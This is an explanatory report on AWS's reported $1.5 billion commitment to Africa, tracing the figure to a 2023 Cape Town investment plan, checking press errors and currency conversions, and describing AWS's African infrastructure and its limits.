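# The AWS pledge of a further $1.5 billion for cloud and AI in Africa

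## What AWS announced in Johannesburg

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and data storage over the internet. On 19 August 2026 its general manager for sub-Saharan Africa, Jyoti Ball, told a conference in Johannesburg that AWS had committed a further $1.5 billion to Africa. *AI and cloud set to transform Africa* (Gibson, 2026) reported the speech the same day. Three weeks later, *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa's cloud, AI future* (Malinga, 2026) said the commitment runs to 2029 and put the company's investment since 2018 at over $819 million. The $2.3 billion in that headline is the sum of the two amounts. Both amounts match a plan that AWS first published in 2023 for its data centres in Cape Town.

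### What AWS rents out

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over a network instead of owning the machines. A shop that expects a rush in late November can rent extra servers for a few weeks and give them up in December. If it owned its servers, it would have to buy enough for its busiest day and leave many of them idle the rest of the year.

The AWS product at the centre of this business is Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which went on sale in 2006. According to *Amazon EC2 marks 20 years of cloud computing growth* (Mitchell, 2026), it began as virtual servers that ran Linux and were billed by the hour. A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that works like a whole computer for the person renting it. AWS started with one type of server in one location and now offers more than 1,200 types in 39 regions.

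A region is a group of linked data-centre sites in one area from which a provider sells its services. AWS builds its regions out of Availability Zones. When it opened its Cape Town region in 2020, AWS explained that each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security. The zones are far enough apart that a single accident is unlikely to stop two of them, but close enough that data moves between them with very little delay. Cape Town has three zones, and a bank can run its payment system in two or three at once so that customers can still pay if one fails. South Africa has had long spells of planned power cuts, known there as load shedding, and AWS fitted the Cape Town zones with back-up power to keep them running during the cuts.

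A rented server can in principle be anywhere with a good connection, and for years African customers rented theirs abroad. MiX Telematics, a vehicle-tracking company, used AWS sites in Ireland, Australia and the United States, according to one of its executives in AWS's *Amazon Web Services to Open Data Centers in South Africa* (2018). This distance added delay because each request and its answer had to travel between continents. The bank Absa expected that shorter delays from a South African site would let it move more of its work to AWS.

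South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) governs how organisations handle personal data, and some customers must keep their records in the country or prefer to. AWS promised these customers that data stored in Cape Town would stay there unless they chose to move it.

The case on price is more mixed. MiX Telematics thought an African region would eventually make its 700,000 vehicles cheaper to support, but, like Absa, it was a customer AWS had picked for its own press release. A data centre in Cape Town does not by itself protect a South African firm from the exchange rate. Mark Walker, co-founder of Transformation for Innovation, said in *Tech’s top brass to present at ITWeb Cloud Summit 2026* (Tredger, 2026) that finance chiefs were fighting "cloud bill shock", which he blamed on dollar prices and a volatile rand.

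### AWS in South Africa, 2004 to 2020

Amazon opened a development centre in Cape Town in 2004, long before it had data centres there. The centre worked on networking, customer support software and the technology that became EC2. Chris Pinkham led the small EC2 team. Gibson reported that David Brown, a team member who later became an AWS vice-president, recalled at an AWS summit in Sandton that the team had brought together South African engineers and students from four of the country's universities.

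Accounts differ on when EC2 was created. In the 2018 press release, Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said the Cape Town centre had built the original version 14 years earlier, which would be 2004. The AWS blog post on the 2023 plan also gives 2004 for the founding of EC2. *AWS CEO praises CT developers* (Gilbert, 2016) gives 2005, Connecting Africa's *AWS Cape Town data centers officially live* gives "2005/2006", and Amazon's *Firing up cloud machines like elves on roller skates* places the invention around 2006. These dates probably mark different stages of the same work. *Building South Africa's Digital Future* (Hickman, 2026) uses 2004 only for the opening of the centre where engineers created EC2, and the product reached customers in 2006.

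GeekWire's *AWS at 20* reports a dispute over how far EC2 grew out of a planning process that Jassy led and how far it arose independently. Amazon could not find Jassy's original planning paper of September 2003 when GeekWire asked for key documents. Nobody in the dispute seems to doubt that the team in South Africa built the service. In its blog post, AWS goes further and claims that the "modern cloud revolution" started on South African soil. That gives South Africa too much credit, since Amazon also traces its cloud business to S3, a storage service it launched in 2006.

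The software for EC2, Amazon's service for renting out computing power, was written in Cape Town, but the machines were elsewhere. AWS opened an office in Johannesburg in 2015, with staff to sell its services and help customers use them. In 2017 it extended Direct Connect, a private link into Amazon's network, to Africa. In May 2018, about twelve years after EC2 went on sale, AWS opened its first infrastructure on the continent, small sites in Cape Town and Johannesburg that keep copies of web content close to users.

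On 25 October 2018, AWS announced that it would build a full region in Cape Town and open it in the first half of 2020. It already had large South African customers, including Standard Bank, the insurer Old Mutual and the supermarket chain Pick n Pay. The region opened on schedule in April 2020 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS’ first cloud region in Africa comes online*, 2020). It was the company's 23rd region.

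### The speech and the two reports of it

AWS holds free one-day summits in many cities to show its products to developers and customers. It listed the 2026 Johannesburg summit for 19 August at the Gallagher Convention Centre, with a keynote from 10:00 to 11:30, and named Ball first among the speakers. According to Africa CEO Forum's *Jyoti Ball*, the AWS manager has worked in the technology business for more than 30 years, including at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Capgemini and Computer Sciences Corporation. The other speakers included Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and senior technology executives from two South African banking groups, FirstRand and Standard Bank.

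Gibson's report for the trade site IT-Online is time-stamped 11:33 local time, three minutes after the keynote was due to end. It quotes both Ball and Randery, so it almost certainly describes that session. In *$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI*, Malinga (2026) wrote on 21 August of "this week's" summit. Malinga's later article for ITWeb, another South African technology publication, came out on 10 September and said only that Ball had spoken "recently". *AWS Commits $1.5bn to Africa Through 2029 and Makes the Leapfrog Case* (Whitehead, 2026) followed two days later. Anyone who read only the September articles would naturally assume the announcement was made that month.

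The two main reports agree on most of what AWS claimed, though not on all of it.

| Claim | Gibson, 19 August | Malinga, 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Invested since 2018 | $890 million | over $819 million |
| Further commitment | $1.5 billion, no end date | $1.5 billion until 2029 |
| AWS services on sale in Cape Town | 154 | 154 |
| People trained in cloud and AI skills | 1 million | over 1 million Africans |
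| Source for AI adding 4 percentage points to Africa's GDP | World Economic Forum | International Monetary Fund |

Gibson's figure of $890 million is very likely a mistake, since AWS's own documents give $819 million. A reporter publishing within minutes could easily mishear "eight hundred and nineteen" as "eight hundred and ninety" in a conference hall, though this explanation is a guess. With Gibson's figure, the total would round to $2.4 billion. Malinga also seems more reliable on the GDP estimate, linking to a July 2026 page on the International Monetary Fund's site.

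Malinga also quotes Ball on the money: "We've committed a further $1.5 billion until 2029." The quote does not give the date of the commitment, and someone who had not heard of the 2023 plan could take "further" to mean a new decision. Malinga describes the $819 million as investment in infrastructure, while the summary that ITWeb attached to the article also includes skills training. AI is in the headline because it was the theme of the speech, but neither journalist mentions a sum set aside for it.

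Most of the speech, as reported, was about what African companies might do with the technology. Ball argued that AI would let them skip stages of development, as mobile phones had let the continent skip landlines, and gave examples from AWS's customers. An East African insurer had taken a product from concept to working service in 20 days with the help of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. A financial company serving informal shops used generative AI for legally required identity checks, which made it worthwhile to serve customers who had been hard to reach. Malinga's account names neither company, so an outsider cannot check the claims.

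The third example is a named company, Aerobotics of Cape Town, which uses AWS software to monitor the health of 65 million trees from drone, satellite and mobile-phone images. Ball said it had expanded into 18 countries. Aerobotics is a real success for AWS, but an old one, because AWS had already named it as a customer in 2018, before AWS had a region in Africa.

### Other sums, and AWS's own figures

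In the same months, the African press reported several other AWS and Amazon figures that are easy to confuse with the pledge. Malinga's August article was about a $1 billion AWS business, announced in June, that sends engineers to work inside customers' companies and build AI systems with them. The business is global, although the article's headline was about African AI. The customers AWS named were mostly American, such as the National Football League and Southwest Airlines, and none were African.

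In November, *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) described a programme for health charities, government agencies and research institutions, including Kenyan providers. Such credits pay for the use of AWS services, not for data centres in Africa, and the programme is separate from the $1.5 billion.

A week later, Robert Koen, managing director of Amazon in sub-Saharan Africa, said that Amazon had invested more than $2.12 billion in South Africa over the past decade, as Malinga (2026) reported on 17 November in *Amazon's growing SA footprint drives talent demand*. This figure is the most likely to cause confusion, because it is close to $2.3 billion but measures something different. It covers all of Amazon, which in South Africa runs an online shop with four warehouses and a large customer-support operation as well as AWS. It also counts only money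 already invested, whereas about two thirds of the $2.3 billion is a commitment running to 2029. Koen gave no breakdown, so his figure does not show how much AWS has spent since the summit.

As of early December 2026, AWS does not seem to have issued a press release about Ball's figures or added to the $1.5 billion. Its events page for the summit gives no investment figures. The round-up of company news that AWS (2026) published on 24 August mentioned a new site in Las Vegas and an extra Availability Zone in London but not Johannesburg, which would be odd if the company regarded the $1.5 billion as a new decision.

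The closest thing to a written statement is AWS's *South Africa Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), a short document mostly about energy, water and community work. It puts the company's investment since 2018 at over R15.6 billion ($819 million), with a further R30.4 billion ($1.5 billion) committed by the end of 2029. The dollar amounts match those given at the summit, but the fact sheet links the money to the Cape Town region, while press reports described it as investment in Africa.

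## Where the $2.3 billion comes from

The rand amounts in AWS's 2026 fact sheet first appeared in an economic impact study of its Cape Town region, which AWS published on 13 April 2023. AWS had spent R15.6 billion on the region from 2018 to 2022 and planned to spend another R30.4 billion by 2029. The total over those twelve years is R46 billion, which is the $2.3 billion in Malinga's September 2026 headline, converted to dollars.

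The AWS fact sheet gives the $1.5 billion in both dollars and rand. The rand figure, R30.4 billion by the end of 2029, is the same as in the earlier commitment, and both start in the same year. The $1.5 billion is therefore probably not a new decision.

### The plan of April 2023

AWS released the study on the day of the South Africa Investment Conference in Johannesburg. The government has held the conference since 2018 to collect pledges from local and foreign investors, according to fDi Intelligence's report on the 2023 meeting. President Cyril Ramaphosa told the delegates that almost 70% of the R1.14 trillion pledged at the first four conferences had been completed or was on its way. A company has an obvious reason to present a large figure at such an event, and the R46 billion figure is larger than the R30.4 billion one because it includes five years of past spending.

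AWS worded the plan cautiously at first. It used "up to" in the headline of its press release, which ITWeb published as *AWS plans to invest up to R30.4bn into its cloud infrastructure*. In the text it left out "up to", but wrote only that it "plans" to invest the money and "estimates" the total. Amrote Abdella, then its general manager for sub-Saharan Africa, was firmer in an interview for Business Day's *No heads in the AWS cloud*: "The R46bn is our commitment in terms of our investments." By 2026 AWS was calling the R30.4 billion "committed investment" in its fact sheet.

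According to Business Day, the study drew on Amazon's own financial projections, which the company can change when demand changes. AWS set no yearly targets in the press release, so outsiders have nothing to measure progress against before 2029.

The forecast also dates from a period when AWS's growth was slowing. Daily Maverick's *Amazon pledges further R30bn SA investment as group cloud computing growth slows* (2023) reported the plan alongside Amazon's warning to investors about the slowdown. AWS revenue had risen 16% in the first quarter of 2023, and some analysts thought growth could fall below 10%. If African demand has since grown faster than Amazon expected, AWS may end up spending more than R30.4 billion, but it has not published a revised forecast that would show this.

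### What AWS counts as investment

When a company reports its investment in a data centre, readers usually think of capital expenditure, which is money for buildings and equipment that will last for years. Wages and electricity bills are operating expenditure, the cost of keeping the place running. AWS counts both. In the press release it defined the R15.6 billion as "all cash expenses directly attributable" to the Cape Town region, and gave these examples:

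- imported equipment and software
- construction labour, materials and services
- pay for employees and contractors
- utility fees and the cost of facilities

Business Day described the full R46 billion in the same way, as capital and operating expenditure for building, connecting, running and maintaining the region.

AWS counts operating expenditure as investment, so its figure is larger than a count of construction alone. Suppose a company builds a data centre for R1 billion and spends R100 million a year running it. After seven years it has invested R1 billion by the usual measure and R1.7 billion by AWS's, and the AWS total would keep rising each year even if the company built nothing more. AWS did not split the R30.4 billion into capital and operating expenditure in its press release, so readers cannot tell from it how much new computing capacity Cape Town will get.

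Some of the money leaves South Africa to pay foreign suppliers for imported equipment, which AWS describes as "highly specialised and proprietary". These imports count towards the total, as local wages do, but the press release gives no figure for them.

It is less clear whether training belongs in the sum, although the summary of Malinga's September 2026 article included it. Under the 2023 definition most training would not count, because a course for students is not an expense of running a data-centre region. But AWS's blog post on the study listed training and support for small firms as part of the company's investment. The post mentions R340 million in credits for start-ups and a R365 million programme for small black-owned technology businesses. Even if AWS counted both in full, they would make up about 1.5% of the R46 billion, so the uncertainty hardly affects the total.

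### From rand to dollars

AWS's two dollar figures imply different exchange rates. Dividing R15.6 billion by $819 million gives about 19.05 rand to the dollar. At that rate, R30.4 billion is $1.596 billion, which rounds to $1.6 billion, not $1.5 billion. AWS may have rounded down or converted the two sums at different times. Using the same rate for both would give a total of $2.4 billion, $100 million more than the September headline figure.

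Journalists had already converted the R30.4 billion pledge into several other dollar figures. Sehloho's *Amazon Web Services to invest $1.8B in South Africa* (2023) gave the highest, $1.8 billion. CIO Africa's *AWS To Invest $1.6B Into Its Cloud Infrastructure In South Africa* and African Review's *AWS to invest in South African cloud infrastructure* both gave $1.6 billion that year. CIO Africa's *AWS Investment In Africa To Reach $1.7B By 2029* gave $1.7 billion in 2024.

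| Source | Spent, 2018–2022 (R15.6bn) | Further pledge (R30.4bn) | Rand per dollar implied by the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehloho, 2023 | not given | $1.8 billion | 16.9 |
| CIO Africa, 2023 | about $855 million | $1.6 billion | 19.0 |
| African Review, 2023 | $800 million | $1.6 billion | 19.0 |
| CIO Africa, 2024 | $874.54 million | $1.7 billion | 17.9 |
| AWS fact sheet, 2026 | $819 million | $1.5 billion | 20.3 |

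Some of these figures are inconsistent. Sehloho put the total for 2018 to 2029 at $2.5 billion, which would make the pledge 72% of the total, but in rand the pledge is 66% of the total (R30.4 billion of R46 billion). CIO Africa's figure of $855 million in 2023 implies an exchange rate of R18.25 to the dollar, the same rate AWS used in its blog post to convert $20 million to R365 million. At that rate the pledge comes to $1.67 billion, so $1.7 billion would have been the better rounding. The rand and dollar figures for 2024 do use a single rate, about R17.84 to the dollar.

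AWS's $819 million figure implies a weaker rand than in August 2026, when Ball gave the speech. Reuters (2026), in *South African Rand Rallies as Gold Prices Climb*, reported on 21 August that the rand had reached 15.9925 to the dollar, its strongest since the attacks on Iran in late February. At that rate, the R46 billion total is $2.88 billion and the pledge alone is $1.90 billion. Two weeks earlier the rand was near 16.33, according to Ncube (2026), in *Rand Near Its Strongest in a Month as Brent Slips Below US$80*, which makes the total $2.82 billion. So AWS gave the lowest dollar figure yet for its pledge in a month when the rand was stronger than in any of the earlier conversions. Most likely, someone copied the dollar amounts from an older document. African Review's rounded figures for 2023 fit a rate of about 19, so the $819 million could date from then, but this is a guess.

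The $2.88 billion figure is only approximate, because AWS spent the R15.6 billion over five years and a careful conversion would use each year's rate. The value of the spending still to come depends on which currency AWS holds itself to. At the rate of 21 August, R30.4 billion was worth $1.9 billion, while $1.5 billion was worth only R24 billion. AWS made the promise in rand and still prints the rand amount first, so R30.4 billion is the better figure to hold it to.

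### How much a year

R15.6 billion over the five years from 2018 to 2022 averages R3.1 billion a year. R30.4 billion over the seven years from 2023 to 2029 averages R4.3 billion a year, or 39% more.

Much of that rise may come from higher prices. AWS did not say in the press release whether the forecast allows for inflation. If it does not, and prices rise by 4.5% a year, R3.1 billion in 2020, the middle year of the first period, would buy about as much as R4.1 billion in 2026, the middle year of the second. The real increase would then be only about 7%.

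Running costs could also explain some of the higher annual spending. The Cape Town region opened in April 2020, so the spending up to 2022 includes less than three years of normal operation, while the pledge covers seven full years. AWS could therefore spend more each year from 2023 without building any faster.

Over seven years, $1.5 billion is about $214 million a year. If it were new money, to be spent between the August 2026 speech and the end of 2029, it would be about $445 million a year, more than twice as much.

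A little over half of the pledge's seven years had passed by the time of the speech. If AWS had spent the money at an even pace, it had already used about R15.8 billion of the R30.4 billion, leaving R14.6 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion by AWS's own dollar figure. About half of what Ball called a "further" $1.5 billion may therefore already have been spent.

On the same assumption, AWS had by then spent over R31 billion in Cape Town since 2018, twice what it reports in the fact sheet. When AWS published the R15.6 billion figure in 2023, it said the sum ran "through 2022". Later statements left out the end date. In August 2024, Chris Erasmus, then its country general manager for South Africa, told a conference that AWS had invested R15.6 billion since announcing the region in 2018, though the figure was 20 months old. In the fact sheet, AWS gives the amount as "over" R15.6 billion, which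 remains true however much it has spent since. Other parts of the document are up to date, such as water use for 2025, so AWS seems to have updated those numbers but not the investment figures.

### How South Africa became Africa

In 2023 AWS and the press correctly presented the plan as spending in South Africa. Reports of the AWS summit in Johannesburg the following year began to describe it as spending in Africa. CIO Africa's report of the $1.7 billion is undated and could be mistaken for a new announcement. It mentions a summit that week at the Sandton Convention Centre, with over 8,000 visitors, 20 years after AWS opened its first South African office. TechCabal's *Head in the cloud* (2024) described a summit at the same place with 8,000 people on 29 August 2024, so CIO Africa's report must come from that week.

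Reporters gave different accounts of Erasmus's keynote at that summit. Malinga (2024), in *AWS reaffirms commitment to SA's infrastructure, job creation*, correctly wrote that AWS would have put R46 billion into its South African business between 2018 and 2029, including the R30.4 billion announced the year before. CIO Africa also had the right rand amounts, but wrote that AWS would spend the R30.4 billion on infrastructure and cloud services "on the African continent". Gibson likewise described both sums as money for building infrastructure in Africa.

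The site's name may have contributed to this. AWS calls it the "AWS Africa (Cape Town) Region", and some journalists shorten the name. BusinessTech's *Amazon to invest R30 billion in South Africa* (2023) used "AWS Africa Region", without Cape Town, when explaining what counts as investment. Readers could easily take investment in the "AWS Africa Region" to mean investment across the continent.

Erasmus also gave the reporters some reason to think the investment covered the whole continent. He spoke of a "drumbeat of investment on the continent" and mentioned new offices and Local Zones, which are small AWS sites that offer a few services close to users in other cities. CIO Africa listed AWS's Local Zone in Nigeria and its development centre in Kenya among the company's investments. But the 2023 definition counts only costs directly attributable to the Cape Town region, so it is not clear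 that either one qualifies. AWS has not said that it widened the definition.

In the 2023 plan, all of the $1.7 billion was for South Africa. Techsoma wrote that AWS had invested over $874 million "in South Africa alone" and planned another $1.7 billion "in Africa". This loose wording could reasonably lead someone in Lagos or Nairobi to expect a good part of the $1.7 billion to go there.

The buildings, wages and electricity bills are in South Africa, but "Africa" reasonably describes the customers. AWS states in the fact sheet that it built the Cape Town region to meet demand "across the continent", and a Kenyan company can rent servers there.

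### How cloud became cloud and AI

The pledge AWS announced in 2023 was for "cloud infrastructure". AI appears in the press release only in the standard description of the company at the end, in a list of services that also includes storage, databases and virtual reality.

By the 2024 summit, AWS was promoting generative AI. It demonstrated Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers use AI models from several companies, and David Brown, the AWS vice-president for computing and networking, spoke at length about what such models could do. ITWeb Africa's *AWS to invest over a billion dollars to boost cloud, AI* (2024) then described the $1.7 billion as a budget for extending both cloud and AI services. TechTrendsKE's *AWS reaffirms its commitment to cloud and AI development in Africa* (2024) also linked the money to AI in its headline, but its text described the money as being for infrastructure.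 The September 2026 headline, with its "cloud, AI future", again linked AWS's investment to AI.

Some of the R30.4 billion surely pays for AI, because customers choose what to run in a cloud region and many now want AI. But AWS has never published how much of the pledge is for AI, and the 2023 plan did not set aside an amount for it.

### Errors in the press reports

Several outlets also got the rand amounts wrong, mostly through simple mistakes. The wrong figures still appear in searches for the pledge.

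TechCentral's *Amazon to invest another R15-billion in South Africa* (2023) puts the further investment at R14.8 billion. That is R30.4 billion minus R15.6 billion, so the writer seems to have mistaken R30.4 billion for the total and subtracted the past spending from it. The same article gives the correct total of R46 billion, which is inconsistent with a further investment of R14.8 billion.

Hypertext gave the total as R44 billion, but the two parts it reported, both correct, add up to R46 billion. It also wrote that AWS had signalled the plan "a few years back" and was now reaffirming it. That would make the pledge even older than 2023. But AWS presented the plan as new in its press release, and fDi Intelligence reported it as an announcement made that day, so Hypertext was probably mistaken. BusinessTech dropped a digit and gave the total as R6 billion, which is less than AWS had already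 spent.

The most misleading error came in September 2024, when African Insider reported $1.7 billion as R1.7 billion. This understated the pledge by a factor of about 18, although the article later gave the R30.4 billion and R46 billion figures correctly.

AWS had already spent R15.6 billion by the end of 2022, according to *WCG welcomes Amazon Web Services R15.6 bn investment and Skills Centre opening* (2023), which the Western Cape's provincial government published in August. The headline could be misread as announcing new money or the cost of the training centre.

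### Is there any money beyond the 2023 pledge?

Ball did not claim that there was a new decision. "We've committed" is a natural way to describe a promise made three years earlier, and the fact sheet supports that reading. The impression that the decision was new comes mostly from the coverage. ITWeb's summary used the present tense, "AWS commits", and so did Whitehead's headline. Malinga had explained in 2024 that the pledge dated from the previous year, but did not repeat this in 2026. Ball could have prevented the confusion by mentioning 2023, or Cape Town, when giving the amount.

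AWS executives have hinted at more spending without naming a sum. After the 2025 summit, *AWS stacks AI capabilities to drive further investment in SA* (Tredger, 2025) reported that the company would increase its investment in South Africa, but gave no amount or date. The 2023 plan already implies higher yearly spending, so continuing with it would make the statement true. In May 2026 Hickman, who manages AWS in South Africa, wrote that the company had "committed to adding" an estimated R80 billion to the country's GDP by 2029. Hickman announced no new investment, and the R80 billion is the 2023 study's estimate of the economic effect of the R46 billion, now worded as a promise.

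The pledge does not seem to cover some of AWS's work in Africa. Two days after Ball's speech, Whitehead (2026), in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, reported a deal with the Kenyan authority behind Konza, a planned technology city. It covers cloud services, training and an Outpost, which is AWS equipment installed on a customer's own premises. At the 2024 summit, Brown said AWS was looking at several more Local Zones in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. Amazon's African headquarters in Cape Town, a R4.5 billion project that a property trust was building in 2024, is also hard to count as a cost of running data centres. Some of this spending may well be in addition to the R30.4 billion, but AWS has not published a total for its spending outside the Cape Town region.

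AWS also has not published what it spent in Cape Town in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Those three figures would show whether the plan is on schedule and how much of the $1.5 billion was still unspent when Ball spoke.

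## What AWS has built in Africa, and the power and water it uses

AWS has only one full region in Africa, in Cape Town. Elsewhere it runs a much smaller computing site in Lagos and several locations where customers can connect to its network. It has also signed an agreement on installing equipment in Kenya. The Lagos site relies on Cape Town for much of what it does, and the equipment in Kenya probably would too.

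### Three zones in Cape Town

The AWS Cape Town region opened in 2020 with three Availability Zones and still has three, according to CloudPrice's *Africa (Cape Town)*, a page that tracks cloud prices. A zone can contain several data centres, so AWS can spend billions of rand on buildings and servers without adding a fourth zone.

AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* states that the zones of a region lie within 100 km of each other. The company designs them to draw electricity from separate substations, according to its *Availability Zones*.

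The 100 km limit keeps copying between zones fast. A bank can set up its database to confirm a payment only after a second zone has stored a copy, a method known as synchronous replication. If the first zone then loses power, the second still has the record. Light takes about one millisecond to travel through 100 km of optical fibre and back, so the bank's customer does not notice the delay. If the second site were in Europe, copying would add at least a tenth of a second to every payment.

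The bank also needs enough working servers after a failure. AWS's *Zonal services* describes a service that needs six servers. The customer rents nine and puts three in each zone, so that six remain if one zone fails. This costs 50% more than renting six. The customer could instead rent six and order replacements after a failure, but other customers may want the same spare machines then.

If two zones fail together, a customer with nine servers has only three left to do the work of six. AWS lost two zones at once in the Middle East in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones had hit two of the company's sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. An AWS status post, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, said that two of the three Emirati zones were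 "significantly impaired". The third zone kept running, but some services there had trouble because they relied on the damaged ones. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the usual recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once.

AWS's three Cape Town zones share a metropolitan area and a national grid. Customers usually protect against losing a whole region by keeping a copy in another one. AWS has no other region in Africa, and the only new ones it has announced are in Saudi Arabia and Chile. A Cape Town customer who wants to use a second AWS region must therefore send data off the continent, which is not possible for customers who have to keep their data in South Africa.

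### What customers can rent there

Ball put the number of services in Cape Town at 154, while an independent list, AWS Fundamentals' *Africa (Cape Town)*, has 151. The gap matters little because the total depends on what counts as a service. For example, the list has eight entries for one database product, Amazon RDS, and five for the Route 53 address system.

More than 50 of the 154 services in Cape Town come with every AWS region, including virtual servers, disks, databases and the tools for controlling who may use them. AWS usually adds about 30 more within a year of opening a region. More than half of Cape Town's services are therefore standard, and AWS chose the rest specifically for that region.

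The full AWS catalogue is larger. In April 2020, when it opened Cape Town, AWS already had over 175 services worldwide, which is more than Cape Town offers six years later. The independent list has no entry for these four:

- Rekognition, which identifies objects and faces in pictures
- Textract, which reads text from scanned documents
- Translate, which translates text
- Lightsail, a simplified package of servers for small businesses

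A service's absence from the list suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is unavailable in the region. The list also leaves out Fargate, a service for running software without managing servers, which AWS says is in every region. A South African company can still use a missing service in another region, but then its pictures or documents leave the country.

The choice of servers is narrower than the choice of services. CloudPrice counts 491 server types in Cape Town out of the 1,469 that AWS sells, or about a third. The biggest gaps are in recent models, such as the x8i, which has a very large memory. Few customers need hundreds of types, but a company that wants the newest hardware may have to rent it abroad.

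It may also find lower prices there. For a common set of servers, CloudPrice lists an average price of about 29 US cents an hour in Cape Town. The region ranks 32nd of 36 on price, about 20% above the cheapest.

### Sites outside Cape Town

AWS's other African sites range from a room of servers to a socket where customers can plug in a cable.

| Site | Status | What it needs from Cape Town |
|---|---|---|
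| Local Zone, Lagos | Open since January 2023 | Starting and managing servers; most other AWS services |
| Local Zones, Johannesburg and Nairobi | Planned in 2022; not open by June 2026 | Would need the same as Lagos |
| Content sites in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria | Open | New content, if the customer's main servers are there |
| Private link, Nairobi | Open since September 2025 | Nothing; it also reaches other regions |
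| Outpost, Konza | Agreement signed in August 2026; no opening date | Starting and managing servers, if AWS ties it to Cape Town |

AWS (2023) announced the opening of the Lagos Local Zone on 25 January 2023, together with sites in Lima and Querétaro. Customers can rent ordinary servers there, attach disks to them and spread traffic between them. One of the five server families has graphics chips, which can run AI models.

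The equipment in Lagos is fairly old. AWS offers C5, M5 and R5 servers there (the number marks the generation). Its Local Zones in Istanbul and Hanoi have C7i, M7i and R7i servers, which are two generations newer, and offer a wider choice of disks. AWS does not seem to have upgraded Lagos much since it opened.

A Nigerian company can run its app in Lagos but will need Cape Town, or another region, for many other services. AWS's file storage service, S3, is available in Istanbul and Hanoi but apparently not in Lagos, so an app that lets people upload photographs would have to store them elsewhere. The same is true of AWS's standard disk backups, which matters to a company that wants all its data to stay in Nigeria. Robin Njiru, who leads AWS's public-sector business in West, East and Central Africa, promoted the Lagos site partly as a way to keep data in the country, according to TechCabal's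 *AWS Launches New AWS Local Zones location in Lagos, Nigeria*. The site can do this for data on its servers and disks, but the company would have to arrange its own backups in Nigeria.

Lagos also depends on Cape Town for control. The user guide from AWS (2025) lists Cape Town as its parent region, which handles some of the commands customers send to their servers and has tools to launch, control and monitor what they have in a Local Zone. If the link to Cape Town failed, servers already running in Lagos would probably keep serving Nigerian users, because the site has its own internet connection. Customers might be unable to start new servers or change existing ones until the link came back. Lagos has only one zone, so there is no second AWS building in the city to take over if the first fails.

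AWS also planned Local Zones in Johannesburg and Nairobi. In February 2022 it named them among 32 cities outside the United States where it intended to open sites within two years (InfoQ, 2022). Chris Erasmus, then head of AWS's commercial business in South Africa, told ITWeb that the Johannesburg site would continue the company's investment in the country. Three years later, *The Lay of the Land (of Local Zones)* (Christian, 2025) described the Nairobi site as still only announced. In June 2026 Lagos remained the only African city on AWS's list, more than two years after the deadline.

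AWS opened a Local Zone in Athens, another city on the 2022 list, in the summer of 2026, so it has not dropped the whole programme. The Johannesburg and Nairobi zones may only be delayed, but AWS has given no new date for either.

### Edge sites and private links

In 2018, AWS opened small sites in South Africa, called edge sites, to hold copies of web content. It added one in Nairobi in 2020 and also has some in Nigeria. When someone in Nairobi watches a popular video, the edge site can send its own copy, so the request doesn't have to reach the company's main servers. This works well for pictures, films and software downloads, which are the same for everybody, but badly for a bank balance, because only the bank's own database has the current figure.

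If the servers in Cape Town failed, the edge sites could keep delivering the copies they already held, at least for a while, but they could not get new content from those servers. An edge site can also serve a company whose servers are in Ireland, and a failure in Cape Town would not affect that company.

In September 2025 AWS opened its first Kenyan site for Direct Connect, a private link service, in a data centre near Nairobi owned by East African Data Centres (AWS, 2025). Customers can run a cable from their own equipment to AWS's network there to avoid the public internet. The site offers connections of 10 and 100 gigabits a second. At 10 gigabits, a terabyte of data, enough for several hundred hours of video, takes about 13 minutes to send.

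The link gives Kenyan companies, such as banks, a steadier connection to any public AWS region outside China, including Cape Town. AWS rents out no servers at the Nairobi end, so the cloud services themselves run outside Kenya.

### The Outpost at Konza

The Outpost in the Konza agreement would put AWS servers in Kenya. *Konza, Amazon Partner to drive Kenya's digital transformation* (Omelo, 2026) says the agreement includes "technical leadership and oversight" for setting up the Outpost, help for start-ups, and work with public bodies. ITWeb Africa's *AWS, Konza team up on hybrid cloud infrastructure* also described a signed agreement and said AWS would provide the technical leadership.

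Musoba (2026), in *Konza, AWS Explore Local Cloud Outpost, Startup Center in Kenya*, was more cautious, writing that the partnership "could include" an Outpost and that the two sides were still exploring it. The reports are compatible, since two organisations can agree to work on something before anyone orders the equipment. None of the three reports gave the Outpost's size, price or opening date, or said who would pay for it. AWS normally charges the customer for an Outpost, so the Konza authority may end up buying this one. It would then be odd to count it as AWS investment in Kenya.

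AWS attaches each Outpost to one Availability Zone in one region. Cape Town is the likely region for Konza, though AWS has not said so. According to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*, if the connection breaks, the servers keep running and people on the local network can still reach them, but their owners cannot start or stop any. Software that relies on services in the region may fail. The Outpost stores its measurements and logs for up to seven days and sends them on when the connection returns, according to AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*.

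A power failure is worse. AWS warns that some of an Outpost's services may not restart by themselves after a complete loss of power, and it advises customers to install back-up power. The customer has to provide the building, electricity and network connection, all of which AWS handles itself in Cape Town.

A hospital or ministry might still want an Outpost so that it could keep patient or tax records on Kenyan soil and access them quickly, while using the same software tools as in Cape Town. A single Outpost would fall far short of a cloud region, because it has a fixed number of servers in one building and no backup zones.

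### How far away Cape Town is

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. Nairobi is about 4,100 km from Cape Town in a straight line, so a round trip of 8,200 km takes at least 41 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

The table compares Cape Town with the European AWS region nearest to each city. That region is near Milan for Nairobi and Cairo, and near Zaragoza in Spain for Lagos.

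| City | Distance to Cape Town | Shortest round trip | Distance to nearest European region | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 4,100 km | 41 ms | 5,870 km | 59 ms |
| Lagos | 4,770 km | 48 ms | 3,930 km | 39 ms |
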